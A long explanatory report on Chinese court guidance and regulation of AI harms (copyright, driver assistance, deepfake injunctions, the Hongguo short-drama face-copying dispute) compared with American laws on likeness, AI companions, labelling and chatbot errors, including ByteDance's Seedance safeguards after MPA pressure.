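The Supreme People's Court declined to decide whether AI output can be copyrighted or whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said opinions differed widely during drafting, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The drafters plan to guide lower courts with reference cases and answers to judges' questions until they feel ready to set a rule.

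Two Chinese courts reached different results on AI-generated images, but both made protection depend on evidence of a person's creative choices. In 2023 a man used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman at dusk, and a blogger reused it with his watermark cropped out. The Beijing Internet Court protected the picture because he had chosen the model, written the prompts and adjusted the settings until he liked the result, according to the court's collection of AI cases. The Guangzhou Internet Court has refused to protect an AI illustration because the claimant couldn't prove the creative process, according to Merits & Tree's digest for June 2026.

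The training question matters more to AI companies. If judges required permission for every book and picture used in training, developers would have to buy licences or perhaps retrain their models. For now they can continue as they are, and novelists like those who objected to Fanqie's contract have no clear national rule to rely on.

Authors get help proving infringement when a model produces something close to their own work. Once they show that the AI generated it and that the two works are substantially similar, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about where its training data came from and how it trained the model. The voice actor Shi did not get this help in Chengdu.

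Courts can also order changes to a product without deciding whether the training was lawful. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the company behind an AI image service to stop generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, including by filtering prompts, and to pay 10,000 yuan in damages. The court didn't order the company to delete training data, because the company had used someone else's model. The order to filter prompts probably mattered more to the company than the damages.

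### Driver assistance

After the Xiaomi crash of 2025, people argued over how to divide the blame between the driver and the car. In a guiding case released in February 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that drivers remain responsible while using driver assistance, even if they have left the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The court's 2026 Opinions add that when a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause the same harm, the victim can claim from the driver, the maker and the seller in one case.

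Under the Civil Code article that the Opinions cite, each liable party pays in proportion to its responsibility, or equally if the judge can't determine the proportions. For example, if a crash causes a loss of a million yuan and the judge finds the driver 70% responsible and the maker 30%, the maker owes 300,000. If the driver has no money or insurance, the victim can't collect the other 700,000 from the maker.

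Misleading advertising may worry carmakers more. A passage in the guidance supports buyers' claims over exaggerated descriptions of a car's automation, according to a state television report, *事关辅助驾驶，最高法最新明确* (2026). If a judge finds fraud, the buyer could receive three times the car's price plus a refund, a total of 800,000 yuan for a 200,000-yuan model. A hundred such buyers would cost the maker 80 million yuan. Customers can bring these claims even if officials stop enforcing the industry ministry's 2025 instructions on advertising.

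### Stopping a sexual deepfake

Victims of AI fakes usually need the infringement stopped quickly more than they need compensation. The Civil Code lets a judge issue an injunction before any trial, and Article 8 of the 2026 Opinions explains how to use these injunctions in AI cases. The drafters included it because victims have trouble gathering evidence, finding somewhere to complain and paying for a lawsuit.

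If a woman finds fake sexual images of herself on a forum, with a watermark naming the app that made them, she should first save the pages, with the links and times, because whoever posted the images may delete them. The hidden label that Chinese rules require in AI-made files may help prove which service produced them. She can then pursue several options at the same time.

| Step | What she has to show | Who has to act | What they may have to do |
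|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the app's operator | Initial evidence that the images show her and came from the app, and her real identity | The operator | Stop generating such images of her and block the prompts |
| Notice to the forum | The same, with links to the posts | The forum | Take the images down and pass the notice to the poster |
| Application for an injunction | That the abuse is happening or about to happen, and that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair | The poster, the forum or the operator, as the judge decides | Stop, remove or block before any trial |
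| Lawsuit | That people can recognise her and she did not consent; for damages, normally fault as well | The poster, and a company that ignored her notice or should have known | Stop, apologise and pay |

An official of the Supreme People's Court gave a sexual face-swap as the example when explaining Article 8 to reporters, so a judge should have little doubt that the harm is serious enough. Shen also said that an injunction may go no further than necessary, according to CCTV News. A judge could readily order the operator to block images of this woman, but would need much stronger reasons to close the whole app.

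The Civil Code sets no deadline for deciding on an injunction. The Civil Procedure Law provides for a separate provisional order, and a judge must rule on it within 48 hours in an urgent case. Someone who applies for that order before suing must post security and then file the lawsuit within 30 days. Images can spread to other sites within 48 hours, so the notices may help more than the court on the first day.

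If the victim of a sexual face-swap doesn't know who posted the images, she can sue the forum, and the judge can order it to reveal the user's identity. Whether she can get damages from the app's operator depends on what it knew. The operator of an ordinary photo-editing app will probably owe her nothing if it blocks the images promptly after she notifies it. An operator whose app promotes sexual face-swaps, or offers templates for them, should be liable from the start under the red-flag rule.

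Blocking future images is technically difficult. If the operator blocks only her name, users can still upload her photo. To recognise her face in uploads, the operator would have to store and compare her facial data, which is sensitive personal information. A ban on all sexual images of real people would avoid that problem and protect people who haven't complained, but Article 7 doesn't clearly require one.

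She is much worse off if someone made the images with a model downloaded and run at home, because there is no operator to notify. The Opinions also let courts excuse developers who give away code modules and disclose the modules' functions and security risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). It isn't obvious whether this covers the trained model as well as the code around it. Either way, she would have to pursue the person who made the images and each site that hosts them.

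## One dispute followed through every channel: actors' faces and voices in AI short dramas

In 2026, voice actors, bloggers, film stars, an industry association, two regulators and several courts dealt with the use of real people's faces and voices in AI-made short dramas. Most of the dispute concerns Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app. Hongguo published dated notices about what it had removed and which rules it had changed, so readers can compare its decisions with the events just before them.

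### Why producers copy faces

The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, forecast in 2024 that the market for short dramas would reach about 50 billion yuan that year, more than Chinese cinemas would earn.

AI has made these dramas much cheaper. A typical one costs a few thousand yuan and takes less than five days to make, according to Sixth Tone's *China Issues Draft Regulations on AI Copyright Infringement*, whereas a top human actor charges 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a day for a shoot of seven to ten days. In 市象's *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (2026), a producer called Ziming put the cost higher, at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan for an AI drama of above-average quality and 100,000 for the best. Even 100,000 yuan is less than a top actor's fee for a seven-day shoot.

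The main technical problem is keeping a character's face the same. A heroine may have round eyes in the first half of an episode and narrow ones in the second. A studio head said in Beijing Evening News's *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般* (2026) that the quickest solution is to give the AI photos of a real person from several angles. Some producers also blend a celebrity's features into an invented face. One producer told 极目新闻, in *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸“罗生门”* (2026), that image software sometimes rejects a picture that looks too much like a star, so retouchers alter the features slightly. He said clients usually had permission by the time a drama came out.

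Some resemblances are accidental. Ziming's team owned the rights to the faces it used, but its software kept flagging characters as looking like a celebrity in some frames.

### March and April: bloggers complain before the stars do

Voice actors protested first. In March, several, including cast members of the animated film *Nezha*, condemned AI cloning of their voices, and many people who had posted cloned dubbing deleted their videos, according to the OECD's AI-written summary, *Chinese Voice Actors Protest AI Voice Cloning, Content Creators Remove Infringing Videos* (2026). Public criticism seems to have been enough to get these videos removed, probably because people lose very little by deleting a video.

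Later that month, several bloggers accused the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, a 72-episode AI drama on Hongguo, of copying their faces, clothes and make-up. The bloggers included a commercial model known as Qihai, who recognised herself in an unpleasant innkeeper, and an influencer known as Baicai. Sixth Tone reports that Hongguo took the drama down on 31 March, after more than 41 million views. *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (Cao, 2026) reports that on 3 April Hongguo announced a 15-day ban on uploads by the producer, because the producer had not proved that it had the right to use the faces.

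Public anger best explains this removal, because the industry association and the CAC had not yet spoken, but it probably wasn't the only reason. Hongguo had already removed hundreds of videos over stolen faces in the first quarter of the year, and the Beijing Internet Court had just publicised a judgment for an actress whose face two companies had used in an AI short drama. The bloggers' complaints may therefore have made Hongguo apply an existing policy to a hit that it would otherwise have been slow to check. By the time Hongguo removed the drama, it had attracted most of the viewers it was likely to get.

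On 2 April, the actors' committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations issued a statement declaring that using an actor's face or voice without permission is illegal, even if the video carries a label such as "non-commercial". The committee also objected to companies training AI on existing films. It told platforms to check permissions, remove offending dramas and keep records that actors could use as evidence. It also asked for a fair share of the profits from lawful AI videos, according to the South Korean newspaper 경향신문.

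The committee can't fine platforms or give them orders. But the NRTA, the broadcasting regulator, supervises the committee's parent federation, so companies had reason to read the statement as a sign of what officials would support. Few other groups of workers in China have an approved organisation that can complain on their behalf, and taxi drivers in Wuhan, for example, had to petition the city themselves.

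The CAC published draft rules on "digital virtual humans" the next day. Companies would need a person's consent to use their image, and would have to delete the data if that person withdrew consent. Officials can't have written the draft overnight, so the actors' statement did not cause it, although the same complaints may have led to both.

The studio of the actor and singer Yi Yangqianxi (Jackson Yee) then joined the dispute with a statement on 5 April, and the studios of the actors Zhang Jingyi and Deng Wei followed on 6 April. All three had hired lawyers. Hongguo dealt with 670 dramas on 6 April and another 3,522 within a week, and by the end of the month it had removed more than 10,000 low-quality AI dramas, according to IT Times's *赵丽颖起诉红果短剧 AI“盗脸”风波何时止？* (2026).

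The stars' lawyers, the committee, the CAC's draft and angry viewers all put pressure on Hongguo within about a week, so we can't separate their effects by date. Hongguo removed 10,000 dramas but received only about 1,500 complaints about faces between April and mid-November, so it can't have been acting on complaints one at a time. It was clearing out a whole class of cheap productions, and the disputed faces were only one of their problems.

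### July to October: Hongguo writes its own rules

On 21 July Hongguo raised the quality standards for several kinds of realistic AI drama, including urban romances. The next day it told producers to give main characters clearly different faces, and announced a campaign against faces that appeared in one drama after another. IT之家 reported in *红果短剧将启动专项治理，整治“高频AI脸”* (2026) that the stated aim was to keep viewers from tiring of these faces. One viewer told *Beijing Evening News* that he had to tell characters apart by their clothes.

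The platform's commercial interest best explains these rules. The copyright provisions that IT之家 listed required permission to use other people's photos, costumes and character designs, but did not mention the consent of the person in the photo. A producer could therefore follow those provisions by buying a portrait from the photographer and still violate that person's rights. Companies made the same mistake with the voice actor Yin's recordings.

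In August, Hongguo released a free tool that lets producers check their material for copied faces before they upload a drama. By mid-November they had tested nearly 800,000 items, and the tool had rejected more than 90,000, or about one in nine. This was Hongguo's most useful change, because it can stop copied faces from reaching viewers. Repeated complaints from performers and the risk of lawsuits probably both contributed. On 28 July, claims that an AI drama had copied the face and voice of the actress Yu Shuxin were trending on Weibo, but Hongguo is unlikely to have built the tool in the few days after that. Replacing a face is also much easier before an episode is finished, which gave Hongguo a practical reason to want the tool.

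Complaints continued despite the tool. On 25 August the actor Song Weilong's studio objected to dramas that blended his face and imitated his voice, according to 荔枝新闻's *宋威龙工作室发声抵制AI融脸AI漫剧融脸明星该谁来管* (2026). In September the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions strengthened the legal basis for such complaints.

On 27 October Hongguo announced that it had dealt with 20,426 dramas for exaggerated conflict, recycled plots or repeated faces, according to 凤凰网科技's *红果短剧处置2万余部低质同质化作品，重点治理“换皮”“多人同脸”* (2026). Five days later, the NRTA began a campaign against vulgar and repetitive short dramas. Hongguo had been planning a clean-up since July, but the close timing and shared subject suggest that it wanted results to show the regulator.

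### November: a campaign and a lawsuit

The NRTA's campaign runs from 1 November to the end of December. "Face theft" and "voice theft" are one item on a list that also covers sexual innuendo, money worship, unsuitable content involving children, dramas that producers re-release under new titles, and recommendation pages full of similar shows. In the text Yicai published, the regulator said AI was helping vulgar content return after earlier campaigns, which had removed 75,000 dramas and dealt with more than 1,500 accounts since the start of the year. *新一轮微短剧专项治理启动* (王, 2026) describes the campaign as the third action against short dramas in 2026 and the first to cover AI dramas systematically.

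The NRTA had been cleaning up short dramas well before the actors complained, so the campaign isn't mainly a response to them. But an NRTA official said the earlier campaigns had dealt with problems the public often raised, and the actors' complaints probably helped get faces and voices onto the list.

Meanwhile, Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses, had sued the company that runs Hongguo, its owner Beijing Douyin Information Service, and a man surnamed Shi. Zhao alleges that dramas on Hongguo blended her features into their characters and that some used her picture on their covers. She wants the defendants to stop, apologise publicly and pay 810,000 yuan, according to 三立娛樂星聞's *有夠狂！趙麗穎連抖音母公司也一起告 求償400萬、4.3萬部短劇慘遭清洗* (2026). The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing heard the case online on 10 November. Li (2026), in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*,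 reported that the case was trending two days later on Weibo, where users posted clips of characters who looked or sounded like her. 凤凰网科技 cautioned that no public court document had confirmed the details of her claim at that point. The court had not ruled by 2 December, according to the entertainment blogger 毒舌大婊姐 (2026) in *刘浩存工作室发声明抵制AI换脸，近期有多名艺人就AI“融脸”“换脸”问题公开维权*.

The sum is trivial for ByteDance, but the court's view of Hongguo's duties could matter far more. The lawyer Lin Feiran told China Youth Daily that Hongguo reviews dramas before releasing them, so it may not escape liability by taking them down after a complaint. Douyin, as a host of other people's videos, has a better chance of relying on the notice rule. If the court agrees about Hongguo, the company will have to worry about every drama it approves, even those nobody has complained about.

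One commentator in *IT Times* thought that a platform that chooses what to release should pay for checking it. Another replied that comparing every frame with every real face would cost too much. Hongguo's own tool has already checked hundreds of thousands of items, which weakens the second argument a little, but software can match a face only if it has a picture to compare it with.

On 17 November Hongguo published its results on copied faces. By the end of October it had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 dramas and had caught 99% of them itself in advance, according to CCTV Finance's *红果短剧，最新公告！* (2026). It had upheld about 60% of the complaints it received, and it admitted that blended or altered faces sometimes got past its checks.

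Zhao's lawsuit and the attention it drew explain why Hongguo published the figures that week much better than they explain the removals themselves, which 三立娛樂星聞 presented as a response to the suit. The count stops in October, and the public learned of the suit in November. ByteDance would have received the court papers before the hearing that month, but the case is unlikely to have prompted work that began in April.

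The 99% also counts only the copies that Hongguo knows about, so it leaves out any that neither its software nor a complainant noticed. The figures are hard to reconcile too, because 60% of 1,500 complaints is about 900, while 1% of the dramas is only about 440. Several people may have complained about the same drama, which could explain the gap, but outsiders can't check this.

Complaints continued after the notice. The actor Peng Yuchang's studio objected to blended faces on 21 November, and the actress Liu Haocun's studio threatened to sue over her face and voice on 1 December.

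### Jobs, vulgarity and profit

The measures seem poorly suited to protecting human actors' jobs, though that may have been one of the officials' aims. *Global Times* reported in November that the NRTA had reiterated its support for live-action short dramas, and the actors' committee gave performers a legitimate way to lobby. But neither the NRTA's campaign nor Hongguo's rules limit how many AI dramas a company may make, and a producer who can't use a star's face can license a stranger's. Actors and models charge 800 to 1,000 yuan per drama for this, and ordinary people about 200 yuan a year, according to *Beijing Evening News*. A fee of 1,000 yuan is about 3% of the budget for a drama that costs 30,000 yuan to make.

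Consent doesn't satisfy everyone who is worried about AI actors. In April the streaming company iQIYI launched a database through which film-makers could contact celebrities about using their likenesses. It faced a backlash even though more than 100 celebrities had joined, according to AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'* (2026). Regulators and platforms have acted on the complaint that companies copy people without permission, which is easy for them to address, but have done much less about the fear that AI will replace actors altogether.

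The wish to control vulgar content explains more, including most of the NRTA's list and its earlier campaigns, which would probably have happened even if no actor had complained. But it doesn't explain why Hongguo removed *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, since the bloggers objected to the use of their faces, not to the drama's morals.

Hongguo's commercial interest explains the July rules and part of the tool. Successful AI characters are valuable. An advertising video with Fang Taozi, the heroine of an AI drama, was listed at 168,000 to 258,000 yuan, depending on its length (袁, 2026, *AI短剧女主都能带货了？*). An advertiser paying that much won't want a real actress to claim the face as hers. Ziming also found that licensed faces saved money, because his team spent less time and computing power correcting accidental likenesses. But popular dramas bring in viewers whether or not their use of faces is lawful,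 so commercial interest alone gave Hongguo little reason to remove a hit.

Hongguo removed *Peach Blossom Hairpin* without waiting for a judgment against it or for the NRTA's autumn campaign, so neither was necessary for the removal. We can't tell from this one dispute what Hongguo would have done if the stars had kept quiet or the CAC had published nothing. The case is also unusual because the victims included some of the most famous people in China and the regulator already disliked the product. A better test would compare Hongguo with a rival app that faced the same campaign but no celebrity lawsuit. Researchers would also need removal figures from a source other than the platforms.

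### Stars and strangers

| Complainant | What happened to the drama | Latest known legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Qihai, a commercial model | Hongguo removed it | Her suit was undecided in late November |
| Feng, a little-known advertising actress | It stayed online, but the producer changed the face | The producer was suing her in August |
| Yu Shuxin, a star | Hongguo said it had dealt with the content | No suit reported |
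| Zhao Liying, a star | Not public | Her suit was undecided in early December |

Feng's experience was the worst. On 24 July she came across an AI drama whose heroine looked like her, down to the angle of a few strands of hair in photos she had posted two years earlier. One of her WeChat contacts worked for the production company and could have seen the photos. The company denied using them and refused to show her the prompts it had used to generate the character. Feng posted a video about it and reported the drama to the platform hosting it, but the report failed. A woman who worked on the drama said the platform had examined the production files and found no infringement.

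The company then sued Feng for harming its reputation. It also gave the heroine a new face in the next episode, on 14 August, because the old one had attracted too much bad publicity. Public attention thus got Feng, an unknown woman, a change she might have won in court, but it also led to the lawsuit against her. It is unclear whether she was right. AI faces tend towards a conventional average, as an expert from the Beijing Science Center told *Beijing Evening News*, so many good-looking people will find one that resembles them.

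Fame matters partly because a resemblance may be chance. Pan Tianhong's followers recognised his copied voice, and Zhao Liying's fans will collect clips of characters who look like her, but someone unknown may never see the drama that uses their face. Two people who spoke to *Beijing Evening News* thought AI characters looked like them but weren't sure, and didn't know what to do. Both remembered uploading photos to AI editing apps. The lawyer Zhao Zhanling told Cao that producers often call such a resemblance a coincidence, and that collecting evidence and suing can cost more than an ordinary person can afford. Stars have studios and lawyers for this, and at least one, the actress Dilraba Dilmurat, has won a case over an AI face-swapped drama, according to 市象.

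Automatic checks probably widen the gap between celebrities and unknown people. The warnings Ziming described were about celebrities, whose pictures are easy to collect for comparison. A filter like that would miss a copied stranger unless she gave the platform her own photos, and it gives careless producers a reason to copy people it can't recognise. Unknown people also face risks when they license their faces. Recruiters asked a *Beijing Evening News* reporter for a photo without make-up, marked "image authorised", before they offered a contract.

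Still, the first and clearest success, the removal of the popular drama *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, did not depend on fame. Bloggers and models got it removed. Several of them had complained at once, and they had dated photos online that anyone could compare with the characters.

The removal didn't solve the problem for Qihai. In June she began to see advertisements for AI dramas with faces very similar to hers, and in November she wrote that her face had become a stock villain in these dramas. She suspects that the producer of *Peach Blossom Hairpin* used her pictures to train a model that others now use, but she hasn't proved it. Her lawyer told 荔枝新闻 that Qihai wants her features taken out of the database but can't sue over dramas that nobody has made yet.

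## Chinese and American rules on consumer harms compared

China has one Civil Code and one main regulator of public AI services. American rules on copied faces, AI companions, labels and false answers come from state legislatures, Congress and judges, and some are still bills. Qihai, the model whose face keeps appearing in AI dramas, would find her chances harder to predict in an American court, where they would depend partly on the state. Even so, the two countries have objected to many of the same things, often within a year or two of each other.

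### Copied voices and faces

Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and often their voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after an advertising agency hired someone to imitate her in a Ford commercial. The judges limited their ruling to the distinctive voices of widely known professional singers. Yin, the voice actor who won in Beijing, would not have met that standard.

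A more recent case in New York is closer to Yin's. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings to clients who, they allege, promised to use them only for research or test scripts. They later sued the AI company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and held that copyright doesn't protect a voice itself, but let the actors pursue claims under New York's law on the commercial use of a person's identity. The Beijing judges had made the same distinction between copyright in a recording and a performer's right in her own voice.

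Legislators have added to these older rights:

| American law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publicity laws | Mostly commercial use of someone's identity | The person copied | Order to stop, damages, sometimes punitive damages |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Real or simulated voices, and tools made mainly to copy people | The person, or a record company with an exclusive contract; prosecutors | Order to stop, damages; criminal penalties |
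| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Removal within 48 hours; criminal penalties for posters, civil penalties for platforms |
| NO FAKES bill | Unauthorised digital copies of anyone's voice or likeness | The person copied | Removal and damages |

The ELVIS Act protects any voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, which is close to the Chinese test of recognisability. It also makes companies liable for tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying, though this probably wouldn't cover a general video model such as Seedance. Tennessee is the centre of the country music business, and musicians and record companies lobbied for the law after a fake song imitating Drake and The Weeknd spread in 2023.

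The TAKE IT DOWN Act began with victims who had much less influence. A classmate made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Snapchat took about nine months to remove them, and did so only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz sponsored the bill. First Lady Melania Trump then backed it strongly, and it passed with overwhelming bipartisan support, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could therefore owe about $5.3 million.

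The FTC has also opened a website where victims can report platforms that respond too slowly or have no removal process (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026), similar to the complaints hotline of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The American deadline is more precise than China's notice rule, which only requires companies to act promptly. But the deadline applies only to intimate images, and the only copies a platform has to remove are identical ones it knows about. A slightly altered picture may need a new request.

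The NO FAKES bill would go further by creating a federal right in one's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, but the full Senate and the House still had to vote (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times, 2026, *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*), about 21 times the $35,000 that Yin won. Some senators worried that the bill might restrict free speech but expected to resolve this before the full Senate voted (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

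### AI companions

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, and a New York law passed that spring require companies to tell users that a companion is an AI and to refer users who mention suicide to crisis services. China's Companion Measures impose similar duties, but also ban companies from making users of any age dependent on companions. Just Security notes that American law has no equivalent ban for adults.

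American states are moving a little towards the Chinese position on dependence, at least for children. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 will restrict certain manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as reward loops and messages in which a character acts as if the user is abandoning it. These restrictions apply even if the chatbot never mentions self-harm or sex.

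The Chinese and American rules differ more in their remedies than in the duties they impose. In California, a user injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. The highest fine under China's Companion Measures is about $30,000, or two days of New York's maximum, but Chinese officials can also suspend the service and keep it out of app stores.

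Lawsuits had changed American companion services before these state laws took effect. In May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case of Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who sued Character.AI and Google. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and allowed claims that the app was a defective product. That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

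Neither company was responding to a judgment. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, which left the free speech question unresolved. Both companies also faced bad publicity and an FTC inquiry, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits alone achieved. The inquiry, which began in September 2025 and covered seven companies, had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action by the following summer, according to Just Security.

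### Labels on AI-made content

California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to label each file with hidden information about its source. They must also offer users the option of adding a visible mark. In China, content that could mislead people carries a visible mark by default.

From January 2027, large platforms in California must also check for the hidden information and tell users what they find, as Chinese platforms already do. The attorney general and local government lawyers enforce the act, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. California's legislators were worried about fraud and deepfakes in elections, and their rule, like China's, wasn't a response to any one scandal.

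The technical formats differ more than the rules do. Many Western companies use C2PA, an industry standard for recording how a file was made, while China's national standard prescribes its own metadata field. A file can carry both, but software that reads one may not recognise the other.

ByteDance's video editors show that a company's practice can differ from what either country's rules require. In April 2026 the CAC summoned ByteDance over labelling in Jianying. That same month, CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) described using visible watermarks and C2PA in CapCut, Jianying's counterpart abroad. If that description is accurate, ByteDance was voluntarily labelling videos for Americans while falling short of its legal duty to do so for Chinese users.

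### False and harmful answers

China's 2026 Opinions normally require a victim to prove that the company was at fault. Zhao points out that the United States has no national standard for AI injuries, so judges mostly decide cases under existing state law.

Judges in the two countries have sometimes reasoned similarly. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied on the facts that the journalist hadn't believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show any loss. The Hangzhou court relied on similar points when it rejected Liang's claim over a chatbot's wrong answer.

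The countries' rules for websites differ sharply, however. A Chinese website usually becomes liable if it ignores a complaint about a user's post. Under Section 230, a federal law from 1996, an American website is immune from most lawsuits over users' posts even after a complaint. It is unsettled whether this immunity covers text written by a company's own AI model.

American claimants may also be able to win without proving fault. If a court treats a chatbot as a defective product, as Garcia's lawyers argued, its maker can be liable even if it was careful. Chinese law has the same principle for products, but it isn't clear how readily Chinese judges would apply it to a chatbot. American juries can also find companies negligent for their design choices, as a California jury did in March 2026 when it held Meta liable for harm to a young Instagram user, according to Zhao.

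### How similar rules arise without an agreement

The simplest explanation is that people in both countries use similar products and suffer similar harms. A cloned voice can take work from an actor in Beijing or New York, and lonely people in both places become attached to chatbots. Companies also have only a few practical ways to limit these harms. If officials want to discourage long sessions, for example, a reminder to take a break is an obvious choice.

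Governments also learn from incidents abroad, as China's did from the Character.AI case. Singer and Sheehan think Chinese officials may also have borrowed from the text of American rules, because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. They compare California's reminder after three hours with China's after two.

Chinese drafters could have borrowed from California's SB 243, which was enacted in October 2025, two months before the Chinese draft, but the timing doesn't prove that they did. Chinese experts had already listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September. The evidence that Chinese officials learned from American deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that they copied American clauses.

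Incidents involving Chinese AI can also influence debate over American rules. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading supporter of the NO FAKES bill, joined Senator Peter Welch in urging ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). Earlier versions of the bill predate Seedance, but the model gave supporters a vivid new example three months before the committee's vote.

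A company that sells in both countries could spread a norm without either government copying the other. It will tend to offer one version everywhere if maintaining two would cost more than the sales lost by applying the stricter rule to everyone. If a separate Chinese version costs $1 million a year to maintain, and applying an American restriction in China would lose $10 million in sales, the company will keep two versions. Restrictions built into the model are more likely to spread than filters, because training a separate model is expensive, while switching a filter on or off by country is fairly cheap.

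### Seedance and the Hollywood studios

ByteDance's dispute with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big American studios, is a good test of this third explanation. ByteDance wanted to sell a model worldwide, and Americans objected to it while it was still available only in China.

The limits on real people's faces first came from China, after Pan Tianhong's video, and ByteDance had begun to impose them by 10 February 2026. In its first public statement, on 12 February, the Motion Picture Association (2026) accused ByteDance of launching the service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement".

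Blocking uploads of celebrities' faces didn't stop users from making videos of them. A clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop went viral, and the film-maker who posted it said it had taken only a two-line prompt. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, according to SpaceDaily.

Disney, Netflix and other studios sent ByteDance legal demands, and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) sent its own on 20 February. This was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA asked ByteDance to list in writing, within a week, the specific steps it had taken. In mid-March, sources close to ByteDance confirmed to Caixin Global that the company had paused the global release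 of Seedance 2.0.

After a short pause, CapCut was expanding Seedance by 25 March beyond its first seven countries, in South-East Asia and Latin America. Seedance reached the United States on 7 April, after Europe and Japan. CapCut blocked real faces, added filters for copyrighted material and put an invisible watermark in each video. ByteDance also sold the model to businesses in more than 100 countries, initially excluding the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*. These businesses couldn't use realistic faces as source material either, but approved businesses could use a library of over 10,000 virtual people or get permission from real people.

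On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and the image model Seedream. The newer Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro already had stronger protections, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. The agreement therefore confirmed and extended changes ByteDance had been making since the spring.

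American pressure is the best explanation for the copyright filters. ByteDance released the model in China without effective filters, the studios complained within days, and ByteDance added effective ones before the model reached American consumers. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in April that ByteDance had taken the association's feedback, according to Advanced Television's *MPA’s Rivkin*. Rivkin had an interest in claiming success, but the order of events supports his claim. Other pressures probably helped, including a Japanese inquiry into videos resembling anime and an earlier Guangzhou court order that required an AI image service to filter requests for Ultraman.

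It is much less clear that the American norm reached users in China. The announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), names TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, which mainly serve people outside mainland China. It may also cover Jimeng, the Chinese service, because the list includes "among others" and the announcement refers to protecting creative content worldwide. Neither side published the details. If ByteDance built the protections into Seedance 2.5 itself, Chinese users will have them too. If it added them only to the overseas apps, Jimeng may still generate content that Dreamina blocks.

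Researchers could check this by giving both services the same requests for famous characters and comparing how often each one refuses. They would need to repeat the test. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* warned that ByteDance could quietly loosen undisclosed safeguards. The article also noted that the agreement mostly addresses the complaint about what Seedance produces. The agreement leaves open whether ByteDance trained the model on the studios' films without permission, and it gives the studios no obvious payment.

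Other companies' products suggest that separate versions are common. MiniMax built Talkie for users abroad and Xingye for users in China, and Apple uses Alibaba's model only in China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China at all, so it has little commercial reason to adopt Chinese consumer norms. Companies with customers in both countries are therefore more likely to bring American norms into China than Chinese norms into the United States, but they may apply the American norms only in their overseas apps.

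### The case against convergence

Nearly identical rules can give companies quite different reasons to comply in China and California. Chinese officials can demand changes before an AI companion service launches, and they can shut it down without waiting for a lawsuit. California relies more on injured users to sue. Companies in China therefore have a strong reason to satisfy the regulator before anyone complains, while those in California have more reason to reduce the risk that a jury will hold them liable for an injury.

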